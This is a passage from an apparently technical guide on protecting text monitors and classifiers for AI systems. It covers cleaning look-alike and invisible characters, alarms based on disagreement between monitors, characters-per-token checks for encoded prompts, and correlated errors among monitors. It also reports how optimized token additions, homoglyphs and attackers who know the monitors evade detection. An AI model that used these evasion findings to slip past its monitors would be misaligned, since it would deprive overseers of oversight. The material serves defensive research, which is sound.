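RAID is the fairer test, and the list helped little there. It reversed only 0.6 percentage points more of the substitutions, changed more than five times as many unaltered documents, and increased false alarms on unaltered human text for four of the nine detectors. The list may not have caused all four increases. The setup with the full list apparently also collapsed extra spaces, since it repaired them, and one of the four detectors is the classifier whose false alarms rose when Shill and Nandi added that step to the small table.

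The small table's 99.3% is also optimistic, because Shill and Nandi built the table to cover the characters that RAID substitutes, which are nearly all Cyrillic or Greek. DetectRL uses other characters, and the table missed more than a third of them. Its 61.8% there is the more realistic figure for a monitor that reads text from many sources.

A middle option is to shorten the full list, as paultendo does by dropping every entry that NFKC already handles. This reduces the list from about 6,565 entries to about 613 and removes the 31 conflicts. The shorter list is used to reject usernames, though, and nobody has measured its effect on a monitor. Before using it to rewrite text, a builder should run it on a large sample of ordinary messages and read the ones it changes.

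### Training on raw text, cleaning at use

The developer of a classifier can clean the training text, the text the classifier later scores, or both. Mady and colleagues found a drawback to cleaning the training text. They trained their detector of AI-written text partly on RAID. Cleaning turned many of RAID's altered documents back into exact copies of the originals, and the usual removal of duplicates then deleted them. This reduced a sample of 1,892 texts to 1,223, a loss of 35.4%. The deleted texts were the examples that could have taught the classifier to handle look-alike characters, invisible characters and extra spaces.

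They then trained and tested all four combinations, keeping the other settings the same. The detection rates below are at a 1% false alarm rate on a hidden test set of 672,000 texts.

| Training text | Text at use | Detection, all texts | Detection, unaltered texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| cleaned | raw | 79.5% | 95.3% |
| cleaned | cleaned | 94.5% | 95.4% |
| raw | raw | 93.8% | 97.2% |
| raw | cleaned | 96.6% | 97.0% |

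The first row shows what can happen if a monitor is trained on cleaned text and the cleaning step later fails or is left out. Detection fell to 11% for texts with look-alike characters and to 1% for texts with invisible characters. Training on raw text raised these figures to 86% and 74% without any cleaning. Adding a cleaning step when the monitor was in use raised both to 97%, the same as for unaltered text.

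The evidence for cleaning text at use is stronger than the evidence for training on raw text. Each row comes from a single training run, and three runs of one configuration differed by up to 10.7 percentage points on this measure, so the two-point gap between the second and fourth rows could be due to chance. The classifiers trained on cleaned text also had fewer examples, so the comparison can't separate the effect of cleaning from the effect of a smaller training set. Training on raw text is still a sensible precaution, because no cleaning table covers every character and a monitor will sometimes receive one that the table missed.

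Cleaning text at use does little harm to the classifier's results when the text contains nothing to clean. On two other collections, which contain no such alterations, the results stayed the same to four decimal places. On RAID, cleaning lowered detection for nine of the twelve kinds of text, by at most 0.24 points.

Cleaning also helps without any training. Mady and colleagues applied the same cleaning to Fast-DetectGPT with GPT-Neo, and its AUROC rose from 0.604 to 0.875 on texts with invisible characters and from 0.683 to 0.873 on texts with look-alikes. This is encouraging for builders who use a general-purpose language model as a monitor, since they usually can't change its training data.

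The cleaning program strips accents, so "résumé" becomes "resume", and deletes every invisible formatting character. This works because all these texts are in English, but it would damage ordinary text in many other languages.

### Languages, formulas and code

Two invisible characters, the joiner and the non-joiner, control whether neighboring letters connect, and correct spelling in several languages requires them. In a Persian example from the Unicode Consortium, a six-letter sequence means "names of", but with a non-joiner before the last two letters it means "a letter". The Malayalam word for "eyewitness" needs a non-joiner, and the usual Sinhala spelling of "Sri Lanka" needs a joiner.

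UTS #39 contains rules for keeping these characters in names, and a cleaning program could adapt them. The program would keep a non-joiner where it separates two letters that would otherwise connect. In Indic scripts, where consonants can merge into a single shape, it would keep either character where it controls the merging. It would delete them everywhere else. Some unnecessary joiners can still survive in Tamil, because the rules mostly allow them there in places where they make no visible difference.

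Those rules apply only to letters, so emoji need their own exception. The emoji of a woman working at a computer is made up of a woman emoji, a joiner and a laptop emoji. If cleaning removes the joiner, the monitor receives two separate emoji.

Look-alike tables damage correctly spelled words in any language that uses the letters they replace. Shill and Nandi's table turns the first three letters of the Russian word "рост" ("growth") into Latin letters and leaves the fourth in Cyrillic. To avoid this, the program can apply the table only to words that already mix scripts, but it will then miss a word written entirely in look-alikes, such as "scope" spelled in Cyrillic letters. Checking the surrounding text can help, since a single Cyrillic word is more suspicious in an English sentence than in a Russian one.

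How much protection cleaning gives also depends on the script. *No Tokenizer, Still a Gap* (Nemecek, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much room remains after cleaning for hidden marks, which people add to a text by swapping in look-alike or styled characters or by inserting invisible ones. The study used the same sentences in 40 language varieties and 24 scripts. A letter with k interchangeable forms can hold log₂ k bits, so a letter with four forms can hold 2 bits. If cleaning merges these into two distinguishable forms, the letter can hold 1 bit, half its original capacity.

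NFKC removed 96% of the pairs in which one character is a styled version of the other, but kept 93% of the look-alike pairs from different scripts. Its effect on a language therefore depends on which kind of substitute that language has. The next table, which leaves out invisible characters, compares NFKC with a program that finds words mixing scripts in unusual ways and removes the foreign characters.

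| Languages | Capacity left after NFKC | Capacity left after the mixed-script check |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese, Japanese and languages in Arabic script | 36–53% | 94–98% |
| Languages in Latin script | 55–61% | 94–98% |
| South and Southeast Asian scripts such as Devanagari and Khmer | 77–91% | about 65% |

A builder who tests only English would probably choose NFKC over the mixed-script check, but NFKC is the weaker of the two in Hindi. Only the most thorough combination made the marks undetectable in all 40 language varieties. It merged look-alikes, styled characters and spaces, and deleted invisible characters, but it also does the most damage to ordinary text. In 22 of the languages, the sentences already contained some of these invisible characters, though this affected the results only in Khmer.

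NFKC should have removed all the styled pairs, but it removed only 96% because the Python library that Nemecek and colleagues used has older Unicode data that lacks newer characters. Two monitors running the same cleaning code on different library versions can receive different text, so the audit log should include the Unicode version.

Cleaning removes distinctions that scientific text depends on. Mathematicians use bold, script and double-struck letters for different objects, and NFKC converts them all to plain letters. Shill and Nandi's table turns the Greek ρ, which physicists use for density, into "p", the symbol for pressure. The Unicode Consortium recommends NFC for general text and considers NFKC most appropriate for restricted uses such as identifiers.

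NFKC leaves most program code unchanged, because most code is plain ASCII, which no normalization form alters. Collapsing spaces is riskier, since indentation is part of Python's grammar, so the cleaning program should preserve line breaks and the spaces at the beginning of each line. No setting works well when a programmer asks why a full-width bracket makes a script fail, because NFKC would replace the bracket and the monitor would receive code without the error.

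### Which copy to clean

Errors of this kind are tolerable in a copy that only the monitor reads, because no one will follow the recipe in it and the monitor can usually still recognize a harmless recipe when the amount of water is wrong. This is one argument for cleaning the monitor's copy thoroughly and giving the monitored model the original.

But the monitor would then score a text the model never received. The model may misread a word that cleaning has repaired in the monitor's copy. Worse, the removed characters may carry information. If the model can read a message written in invisible characters, deleting them from the monitor's copy hides the message from the monitor but not from the model.

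Security engineers faced this problem in computer networks long before language models. A network intrusion detection system watches the traffic entering a site for signs of an attack. Data travels in packets, which can arrive out of order or overlap, and computers differ in how they reassemble them, so the monitor and the receiving computer may reconstruct different data from the same packets. Handley, Paxson and Kreibich (2001), in *Network Intrusion Detection*, proposed a traffic normalizer, a device that sits in the path of the traffic and removes these ambiguities, so that both get the same repaired version.

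For an AI system, the equivalent is to clean the text once, when it arrives, and give the result to both the monitor and the model. The monitor's score then applies to the text the model reads. But the cleaning program's errors also reach the user, so a recipe may wrongly call for ten and a half cups of water. The network engineers faced a similar tradeoff. In the *Normalization Tradeoffs* section of the same paper, they write that stronger normalization gives more protection but slows traffic and interferes more with what the two ends of a connection are trying to do. They preferred a design that each site could adjust, rather than looking for one best setting.

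Cleaning text as it enters the system also removes evidence of tampering. An investigator who has only the cleaned text can't tell whether someone altered it, and a monitor that never receives the raw text can't react to the tampering.

A third design avoids most of these losses:

1. Store the raw text and a list of the changes.
2. Score both the raw and the cleaned version.
3. Pass the cleaned version to the model.

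The second score often needs no extra run, because the original and cleaned versions are identical when cleaning changes nothing. In RAID, the 47-pair table changed only 2.8% of unaltered documents, though NFKC and collapsing spaces would raise that figure.

The system should normally use the cleaned score to decide whether to flag a text. If it flagged a text whenever either score was too high, it would keep the false alarms that cleaning is supposed to prevent. The raw score is useful mainly for comparison, since a large gap between the two scores can be a warning sign. The list of changes made during cleaning gives a more direct warning. Hundreds of invisible characters in an English sentence warrant review whatever the scores are, though a single non-joiner in a Persian word is normal.

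The amount of cleaning should depend on the text the system handles. A chatbot for restaurant bookings can use all four steps, perhaps with an exception for fractions. A coding or mathematics assistant is better off with just NFC and the removal of invisible characters that serve no purpose. Its monitor can score both the text the model receives and a more thoroughly cleaned copy.

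## Using disagreement as an alarm

An altered text that misleads a monitor often depends on fine details, such as a single character or the place where one token ends. The scores of ordinary texts depend much less on such details. If a system changes these details and scores the text again, a large change in the score can therefore be a sign of tampering. One way to run this check is to compare the scores of the raw and cleaned text.

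The second score can come from the same monitor or a different one. Using the same monitor is usually cheaper and involves only one tokenizer, so a second monitor is worth adding only if it catches alterations that the simpler comparisons miss.

### Feature squeezing

The method comes from image recognition. In *Feature Squeezing*, Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) used it to detect images altered slightly to make a classifier misidentify them. They ran the classifier on each image before and after "squeezing" it, which means removing detail the classifier doesn't need. One squeezer reduces the number of colors, and another smooths out small differences between neighboring pixels. An ordinary photo usually gets the same answer both times. Squeezing often destroys a finely tuned alteration, so the answer for an altered photo tends to change.

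The classifier gives each possible class c a probability, and the gap is the sum of the changes:

gap = Σ | p_original(c) − p_squeezed(c) |

The gap ranges from 0 to 2. If squeezing an ordinary photo lowers the probability of "cat" from 0.9 to 0.8 and raises "dog" from 0.1 to 0.2, the gap is 0.2. Squeezing an altered photo might raise "cat" from 0.1 to 0.9 and lower "dog" from 0.9 to 0.1, a gap of 1.6. The detector runs several squeezers and uses the largest gap, because the operator can't know which kind of alteration to expect.

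Xu and colleagues set the threshold using only ordinary images, so they needed no examples of attacks. They chose a value that no more than 5% of those images exceeded. The table shows the results on other images.

| Images | Threshold | Altered images detected | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.0029 | 98.2% | 4.0% |
| Small color photos (CIFAR-10) | 1.1402 | 84.5% | 4.9% |
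| Larger photos (ImageNet) | 1.2128 | 85.9% | 8.3% |

The thresholds reflect how much squeezing disturbs ordinary images. Scans of digits are nearly black and white, so reducing their colors changes almost nothing and even a tiny gap is suspicious. Color photos change much more, so only a large gap is suspicious. The ImageNet row shows that a threshold set for 5% false alarms can produce a higher rate on new images.

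The detection rates are averages over several kinds of alteration. On CIFAR-10, the detector caught only 21% of the images altered by one of the oldest methods. Xu and colleagues suspect that this method makes larger changes than their squeezers can remove.

The attackers in these tests did not know about the detector. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review of the field, limits its verdict on feature squeezing to such attackers. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) showed that an attacker who knows about the detector can produce altered images that the classifier labels the same way with and without squeezing.

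### Raw text against cleaned text

For text, the cleaning program can serve as the squeezer. If S is the monitor's score, the gap is |S(raw) − S(cleaned)|. If the monitor always gives the same text the same score, the gap is zero whenever cleaning changes nothing, so the false alarm rate can't exceed the share of ordinary texts that cleaning changes. That share was 2.8% in RAID with the 47-pair table alone.

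The comparison can detect only what the cleaning program changes. NFKC, for example, leaves a Cyrillic "а" in place, so a system that compares raw text with NFKC text would get a gap of zero for such letters, however badly they misled the monitor.

Teja, Yadagiri and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling the Attack*, give the difference to a classifier as extra information instead of comparing it with a threshold. The classifier estimates whether a person or a language model wrote a text. A program first cleans the text and measures how much it changed, using the number of single-character edits, the share of words the two versions have in common, their similarity in meaning, and two scores sensitive to word order.

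Suppose the text is "new  tea shop", with two spaces after "new" and a Cyrillic "а" in "tea". Cleaning deletes one space and replaces one letter, for two edits. The two spellings of "tea" count as different words, so the raw and cleaned versions share only "new" and "shop", two of four distinct words, or 0.5. The classifier receives these numbers along with the raw text and learns what they indicate.

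The next table compares this classifier with one trained on altered texts but not given the measurements. Both use ModernBERT, a newer variant of BERT. The figures are detection rates at a 1% false alarm rate.

| Alteration | Training on altered texts only | With the measured differences |
|---|---|---|
| Look-alike characters | 43.5% | 92.1% |
| Invisible characters | 98.7% | 99.9% |
| Typos | 70.0% | 94.8% |
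| Mixed character changes | 59.3% | 91.2% |
| Synonyms | 69.6% | 91.5% |
| Paraphrases | 51.2% | 85.4% |

These are large gains, but the test has several weaknesses. The dataset contains only 1,087 human-written texts, and a tenth of the data went into the test set. A 1% false alarm rate therefore means about one wrongly flagged human text, so a single unusual document could change the results throughout the table.

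The gain on paraphrases is also hard to explain, because cleaning characters can't undo a paraphrase. Teja and colleagues describe their cleaning program too generally to show where the improvement comes from. They altered only the machine-written texts in the comparison classifier's training set. If the other classifier was trained on the same set, it may have learned to treat any large difference as a sign of machine writing. It would then wrongly flag human writing that contains stray characters.

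Shill and Nandi also point out that the study doesn't report how well cleaning would have worked by itself. In Mady and colleagues' test on other data, cleaning alone raised detection of texts with look-alikes to 97% at the same false alarm rate. They also tried adding 30 handmade measurements, such as readability and variety of vocabulary, to their classifier, and detection fell from 96.6% to 94.7%. Those measurements describe style rather than the effect of cleaning, but the result shows that extra measurements don't always help.

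When a system compares the two scores directly, the direction of the gap matters. A cleaned score well above the raw one suggests that the characters were hiding something. If the raw score is much higher, the monitor may only be reacting to the characters themselves, as the log-likelihood detector did with invisible characters. With that detector, an alarm triggered by a gap in either direction would go off for nearly every harmless text with added invisible characters.

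### Standard split against random splits

A system can also change the tokens while keeping the characters the same. *LightDefense* (2025) describes one method, BPE-dropout, which randomly skips some merges when it splits a text. With the toy merge list that turns "unhappy" into unh|appy, skipping the merge un+h gives un|h|appy, and skipping app+y gives unh|app|y.

Earlier researchers used this as a defense and not as an alarm. Wolf and colleagues note that a 2023 study by Jain and others (a different group from Jain, Day and Can) re-split prompts at random before the model read them, to disrupt harmful additions that depend on exact tokens. An alarm would keep the standard split as well and measure how far the scores for k random splits depart from it:

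gap = (1/k) × Σ | S(standard) − S(random split i) |

If the standard split scores 0.20 and four random splits score 0.25, 0.18, 0.71 and 0.66, the differences are 0.05, 0.02, 0.51 and 0.46, and the gap is 0.26.

However, new splits also affect ordinary sentences unevenly. Among the single cuts that raised the loss in Wolf and colleagues' experiment, the top tenth accounted for a third of the total increase, and some sentences were more sensitive than others. Averaging over more random splits reduces the influence of an unlucky cut, but it doesn't make a sentence less sensitive. A fixed threshold would still either raise false alarms on sensitive sentences or miss tampering in stable ones.

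The experiment measured a base model's predictions, so it doesn't give a false alarm rate for a monitor. A builder would have to measure that rate. They would also need a monitor that accepts token IDs as input, and enough computing power to run it k more times for each text.

### Hiding suspicious words

Replacing words with synonyms leaves nothing for a cleaning program to repair. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RTD-Guard*, look for such replacements with a ready-made model whose training consisted of spotting words that another model had swapped into a sentence. The method has four steps:

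1. The ready-made model gives each token a probability of being a replacement.
2. The program hides the k most suspicious tokens behind a mask, a token that stands for a missing word.
3. The monitored classifier scores the original and the masked text.
4. The program squares the change in the classifier's confidence and compares the result with a threshold.

Suppose someone changes "the waiter was kind" in a restaurant review to "the waiter was sort", and the classifier labels the review negative with a confidence of 0.62. The first model flags "sort" as the least fitting word, and when the program hides it, confidence in "negative" drops to 0.21. The squared difference is (0.62 − 0.21)², or about 0.17. In an ordinary review, hiding the least fitting word might lower the confidence from 0.97 to 0.92, a squared difference of 0.0025.

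Zhu and colleagues report better detection than earlier methods against four ways of replacing words. The approach assumes that hiding a few words in an unaltered text changes the score little. This assumption can fail for a monitor that looks for dangerous text, because a single word may make a message dangerous, and hiding it would lower the score even though nobody had tampered with the message. The method reduces this risk by hiding words that fit badly in context, whether or not they are important, but a rare product name may also fit badly.

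### Counting characters per token

Another check takes even less computation because it runs only the tokenizer, not the monitor. A tokenizer usually encodes a common word as one token but splits an unfamiliar string into several short ones. *Broken-Token* (Zychlinski and Kainan, 2025) therefore divides the number of characters in a text by the number of tokens and raises an alarm when the result is too low. In its example, a 613-character English passage takes 128 GPT-4o tokens, or 4.8 characters per token. After a simple cipher replaces each letter with another, the same passage takes 294 tokens, or 2.1 characters per token.

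Zychlinski and Kainan, of the software company JFrog, took about 20,000 English prompts and encoded each in five ways, including writing it backwards and converting it to Base64, which represents data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. They report accuracy but not the false alarm rate. Each encoding produced about as many texts as there were ordinary prompts, so if every error were a false alarm, the false alarm rate would be about twice the error rate. The last column gives this upper limit.

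| Tokenizer | Alarm below | Accuracy on Base64 text | False alarm rate, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 2.69 | 99.6% | about 0.8% |
| GPT-4o | 2.92 | 99.6% | about 0.8% |
| Llama 3.2 | 2.71 | 99.8% | about 0.4% |
| Gemma 3 | 2.81 | 99.4% | about 1.2% |

These rates are lower than those for feature squeezing, but they apply only to English prompts like those in the test, and Zychlinski and Kainan appear to have chosen the thresholds on the same prompts. Other kinds of text come close to the thresholds or fall below them. *LoPace* (2026), a study of prompt compression, used an older OpenAI tokenizer and found 2.8 to 3.5 characters per token in prompts made up largely of code. *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (2026) compared ten tokenizers and found that for most of them the ratio varied almost tenfold, and was lowest for emoji and highest for essays and code. The two studies give different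 impressions of code, so a coding service should measure its own traffic before copying a threshold.

The check also works poorly in Chinese and Arabic, where ordinary text has few characters per token. Zychlinski and Kainan fix this by adding GPT-2's tokenizer, which splits most characters in these scripts into fragments. They decode each token separately and add up the lengths. A three-character Chinese greeting becomes six tokens, each of which decodes to at least one character, so the total is at least six characters. For English, the total equals the original length. The program can use this difference to distinguish a low ratio of characters to tokens caused by the script from one caused by an encoding.

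Here, a second tokenizer adds information about the script of the text without a second model, but a program could also look up the script from the code points.

Look-alike characters would often set off this alarm as well. In Mady and colleagues' test, they multiplied the number of tokens by 3.4 to 4.1, which would reduce a text from 4.5 characters per token to between 1.1 and 1.3. A single altered word in a long text would change the ratio much less. If it added three tokens to a text of 900 characters and 200 tokens, the ratio would fall only from 4.50 to 4.43.

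To find short encoded passages, Zychlinski and Kainan compute the ratio for every run of five tokens. A text of 1,000 tokens has 996 such runs, and each could raise a false alarm. Even if each had only a 0.1% chance of doing so, the text would produce about one false alarm on average.

### Two monitors and one threshold

These comparisons help little when the monitor misjudges a text the same way before and after the change. A second monitor with different weaknesses might still score the text correctly.

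*Repairing Adversarial Texts through Perturbation* (2022) applied this idea to text classifiers. It measures the difference between two models' outputs with KL divergence, the formula that consistency training uses as its penalty D. In one example, both classifiers wrongly label an altered film review "negative", but their probabilities differ enough to raise the alarm. If one model gave "negative" a probability of 0.98 and the other 0.55, for instance, D would be about 0.50.

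With monitors that each give one score, a simple difference is enough. For monitors A and B, the disagreement alarm goes off when

|S_B(x) − S_A(x)| > t.

The operator chooses t using ordinary text. Suppose the monitors score twenty ordinary messages, and the gap is at most 0.10 for eighteen of them, 0.22 for one and 0.35 for the last. If t is 0.22, one of the twenty messages exceeds it, so the false alarm rate is 5%. The table shows the results of using this threshold on five new messages, with each monitor's own flagging threshold set to 0.5.

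| Message | Score A | Score B | Gap | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.06 | no |
| Dangerous and altered, misleads A | 0.08 | 0.91 | 0.83 | yes |
| Dangerous, unaltered | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.05 | no |
| Dangerous and altered, misleads both | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.08 | no |
| Harmless, in a style that B finds odd | 0.04 | 0.46 | 0.42 | yes |

In the third row the alarm doesn't go off, but both monitors flag the message. The fourth row is the real failure, because there is neither a flag nor an alarm. In the last row the alarm goes off although neither monitor considers the message dangerous. An alarm is therefore a reason to look more closely at a message, not proof that it is dangerous. Leong suggests, for example, escalating a message when the first monitor's score is low and the second's is very high, and letting the first monitor block as usual when both are high.

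### Catching inputs aimed at one monitor

Leong, who calls the second monitor a canary, tested this alarm on 100 harmful requests. A search program had added 20 tokens to each request to lower its score on the first monitor, a small DeBERTa classifier. The first monitor let 49 of the requests pass because they scored below 0.5. Two of these had scored below 0.5 before the tokens were added.

The second monitor could be any of three models. Text-Moderation is a small classifier that also starts from DeBERTa. Llama Guard 3, from Meta, and ShieldGemma, from Google, are far larger language models that their developers trained for safety. The operator's threshold t was the 95th percentile of the gaps on clean text.

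| Second monitor | Additions | Alarms, of 49 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | optimized | 37 | 75.5% |
| Text-Moderation | optimized | 46 | 93.9% |
| Text-Moderation and Llama Guard 3 | optimized | 48 | 98.0% |
| All three | optimized | 48 | 98.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | random, same length | 6 | 12.2% |

In the rows with several monitors, an input counts as caught if any of them raises an alarm. Adding Llama Guard to Text-Moderation catches only two more inputs and raises the false alarm rate. How to combine alarms at a fixed false alarm rate is a separate problem. By construction, the second monitor in each pair raises an alarm on about 5% of clean texts, so a service with a million ordinary messages a day would get about 50,000 false alarms a day from one pair.

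The additions may not have caused Llama Guard's twelve misses, because it may have given some of the requests low scores even before the additions. In a separate test, none of the 50 inputs that had misled DeBERTa moved Llama Guard's score from unsafe to safe.

Leong takes the last row of the table as evidence that gibberish alone doesn't trigger the alarm. This is only partly convincing, because the random additions were attached to the same harmful requests. If both monitors still classified a request as harmful, their scores would agree regardless of how they processed the added text. The 12.2% therefore isn't a false alarm rate for harmless messages that contain gibberish.

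The gaps also indicate which monitor is under attack. The four monitors form six pairs. In all three pairs that include the attacked classifier, the gaps were significantly larger with optimized additions than with random ones. The other three pairs showed no significant difference. The alarm therefore depends on having a second monitor that the attacker didn't target.

### Language models as the second monitor

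Leong also asked general-purpose language models to rate the same 49 inputs from 0 to 1. In this test, the alarm instead went off when the second monitor scored at least 0.5 and the first scored below 0.5. Scores of 0.49 and 0.51 would raise this alarm though they differ by only 0.02, while scores of 0.05 and 0.45 would not.

| Second monitor | Detected, of 49 | False alarms on 1,000 harmless prompts | Cost per 1,000 texts |
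|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 41 (83.7%) | 7 (0.7%) | $0.033 |
| GPT-5.1 | 46 (93.9%) | 6 (0.6%) | $0.30 |

Both are older OpenAI models. All ten models that rated the 1,000 harmless prompts had false alarm rates below 1.5%, much lower than the 5% built into the first test. Detection rates varied more, from 49% to 96% across 19 models.

Most of the models gave high scores because they recognized the request, and the added text changed those scores little on average. Under this rule, the alarm is the second monitor's flag on a text that the first monitor passed. The benefit comes from using a more capable monitor, which would catch the same inputs alone. The models' understanding of the request is also limited. GPT-4o mini's detection rate fell from 83.7% to 63.3% when the prompts were in Spanish.

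This setup also exposed an error that can produce false disagreement. Some models reason at length before they answer, but the program allowed them only 16 tokens. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro used up the limit and returned no valid score in any of their 100 attempts each. The program had recorded such empty answers as 1.0, the highest possible danger. For half of its answers to be valid, o3 needed a limit of 46 tokens on harmless prompts and 117 on harmful requests with additions. An operator should treat a missing score as an error and never replace it with a number.

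A disagreement alarm is designed to stay silent when both monitors rate a text as dangerous. In another test, GPT-4o mini was the first monitor and GPT-4.1 the second. The alarm caught one of 50 harmful requests (2%), 20 of which had additions optimized against DeBERTa. The two models' average scores were 0.81 and 0.78, so there was little disagreement to detect. There were no false alarms on 150 harmless queries. The first monitor would flag most of the harmful requests on its own, so the 2% understates how much dangerous text the whole system detects.

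### Attackers who know about the second monitor

The results so far apply to attackers who considered only the first monitor. Leong also tested better-informed attackers, using pairs of versions saved while training one larger DeBERTa classifier.

Attacks that misled the first monitor rarely misled a second one that the attacker knew about but could not access. The second monitor had originally scored the request as unsafe in 28 cases, and its score fell below 0.5 in two of them.

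With full access to both monitors, the attacker did much better, and 11 of 20 inputs ended below both thresholds. Five of these were below the first monitor's threshold before any change. Of the 13 requests that both monitors initially flagged, six (46%) ended below both thresholds. Leong notes that a better search might have succeeded more often.

In a second setting, the attacker also tried to keep the two scores close together to avoid triggering the alarm. The first monitor still flagged 14 of 20 inputs (70%) on one pair of classifiers, but only 3 of 10 on another pair. When the test was repeated on the first pair with 20 new inputs, it flagged 50%. The starting scores are missing for many of these inputs, and some of the inputs that passed had low scores from the start, so the 70% is not a reliable estimate of the protection an operator could expect. Leong found no measurable property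 of the monitors that predicted when the defense would work.

These results resemble those for feature squeezing, which had a high detection rate until attackers took the detector into account. Keeping the second monitor secret probably helps. Changing it regularly might help too, but Leong did not test that for classifiers.

### The role of the tokenizer

The best second monitor, Text-Moderation, almost certainly has the same tokenizer as the attacked classifier, which suggests that different tokenizers weren't the main source of useful disagreement. Leong doesn't say whether the two share a tokenizer, but both start from DeBERTa-v3-base, and a developer who fine-tunes a model normally keeps its tokenizer. This pair also had the largest average gap, 0.90, compared with 0.78 for DeBERTa and Llama Guard, which have different tokenizers. The two DeBERTa classifiers have different training histories,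 which was apparently enough to produce useful disagreement.

Leong also compared pairs from the same family (the two DeBERTa classifiers or the two large language models) with pairs from different families. Whether a pair crossed families explained 1.1% of the variance in the gaps, which is not statistically significant (p = 0.070).

This is weak evidence about tokenizers in either direction. The comparison treats Llama Guard and ShieldGemma as one family, but they come from the Llama and Gemma lines, which use different tokenizers. It also includes the three pairs without the attacked classifier, where there was no special reason to expect disagreement. Leong warns that a result from only four models doesn't show that architecture is irrelevant.

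Leong compared the tokenizers directly by taking 100 random sequences of DeBERTa tokens and found that Llama Guard's tokenizer split the same text into 1.73 times as many tokens. Changing one DeBERTa token can therefore shift several token boundaries for Llama Guard, which might make it harder to mislead both monitors at once. This is only a suggested explanation. The sequences were random rather than the optimized additions, and the tests with full access to both monitors used versions of a single model, which presumably shared a tokenizer.

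### Disagreement about unusual characters

Leong's inputs contained additions that a program had optimized against one particular monitor. The study therefore does not directly test look-alike or invisible characters, which need no tailoring to a particular monitor and can mislead several at once.

Shill and Nandi's detectors of AI-written text give a better idea of what would happen with unusual characters. Shill and Nandi did not test an alarm, but the share of documents each detector flags limits how often two detectors can disagree. If one flags 98% of documents and another flags 81%, they disagree on at least 17% and at most 21%. The table applies this calculation to human-written RAID documents with invisible characters.

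| Detectors | Same tokenizer | Flagged by each | Conflicting flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood and Fast-DetectGPT, both with GPT-Neo | yes | 98% and 2% | at least 96% |
| Log-likelihood and log-rank, both with GPT-Neo | yes | 98% and 81% | 17–21% |
| Log-likelihood with GPT-Neo, Fast-DetectGPT with Falcon | no | 98% and 99.9% | about 2% |

The pair with different language models and vocabularies would almost never disagree. On the other collection, DetectRL, log-likelihood and log-rank both flagged all 1,440 human documents with invisible characters, so they would never disagree there. A builder who added a second tokenizer as an alarm could get less disagreement than one who changed only the scoring formula.

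People had written all of these documents, so they were harmless for these detectors' purposes. An alarm from the first pair would correctly indicate unusual characters, but not whether a machine had written the text. The cleaning program's list of changes also shows unusual characters, and it doesn't require a second monitor.

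## Choosing and combining monitors

A cleaning program's list of changes can show that someone altered a text, but only the monitors can assess whether the text is dangerous. A builder adding another monitor has to choose how it should differ from those already running. It could use a different tokenizer, come from a different model family, be trained on different data, or simply be better at the task. The builder also needs a rule for combining the monitors' scores, and some rules discard what a different tokenizer adds.

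### Errors of reading and errors of judgment

A monitor that sorts restaurant reviews into complaints and praise can make errors of reading and errors of judgment. Suppose a customer writes "The soup was cold" with a Cyrillic "о" in "cold". The tokenizer breaks the word into fragments that the model can't interpret, and the monitor misreads the complaint as praise. Suppose another customer writes "The soup had the temperature of a mountain lake" in ordinary letters. The monitor receives every word intact but misses the complaint because it misjudges what the sentence means.

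To tell whether a miss comes from the tokenizer or from the monitor's judgment, a tester can retype the text in plain characters and score it again. Suppose the monitor misses 30 of 200 complaints with altered characters and catches 24 of those 30 after retyping. Another tokenizer could help with at most about 24 of the misses, and cleaning the text before scoring may fix most of those more easily. Catching the other six would take a monitor with better judgment.

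The boundary between errors of reading and errors of judgment isn't perfectly sharp. In Wolf and colleagues' experiments, some splits weakened a model's refusal signal much more than its grasp of the topic, so a model can recognize the words and still judge them differently because of how they were split. Under the retyping test, this counts as an error of reading, which is reasonable because restoring the usual tokens fixes it.

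### When two monitors miss the same text

A second monitor helps only with texts that the first one misses. Let m₁ and m₂ be the shares of dangerous texts that two monitors miss, and let r be the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if the misses overlap only as often as chance would produce, and it rises as the monitors miss more of the same texts. Then

both miss = m₁ × m₂ + r × √( m₁(1 − m₁) × m₂(1 − m₂) ).

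The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from shared weaknesses. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) uses this formula for pairs of models that accept the same false claim. They found an average correlation of 0.36 within model families and 0.26 across them. The table applies these values to invented miss rates.

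| Second monitor | First misses | Second misses | Correlation | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same family | 20% | 20% | 0.36 | 9.8% |
| Another family | 20% | 20% | 0.26 | 8.2% |
| Same family, more skilled | 20% | 10% | 0.36 | 6.3% |

Halving the second monitor's miss rate helps more here than switching to another family. Gorbett and colleagues found an even smaller benefit from switching when they tested 15 open models from five families. They used two kinds of probe to read each model's verdict from its activations. With one kind, both models in a pair accepted 9.8% of false claims when they came from the same family and 8.9% when they didn't. With the other kind, same-family pairs did slightly better, at 8.4% compared with 8.9%. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so a builder learns far more by measuring a particular pair than by checking who made the models.

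### The effective number of votes

For larger groups, researchers often summarize the overlap as an effective number of votes, meaning how many independent monitors would carry as much information as the correlated ones in use. Suppose k monitors make errors with the same variance s², and every pair has correlation r. The variance of their average error is (s²/k) × (1 + (k − 1)r), while n independent monitors would have a variance of s²/n. Setting the two equal gives

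n = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r).

In practice, r is the mean correlation over all pairs. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) points out that the result is exactly a ratio of variances only if all the monitors' errors have equal variance. The result is still a useful rough measure for monitors with similar error rates.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine language models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-32B. Each judge read two sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. One hundred people had already labeled each pair of sentences, and their most common answer counted as correct. Over 1,000 pairs, the judges' errors had a mean correlation of 0.391, so the panel was worth

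9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 votes.

At that correlation, no number of judges could be worth more than 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

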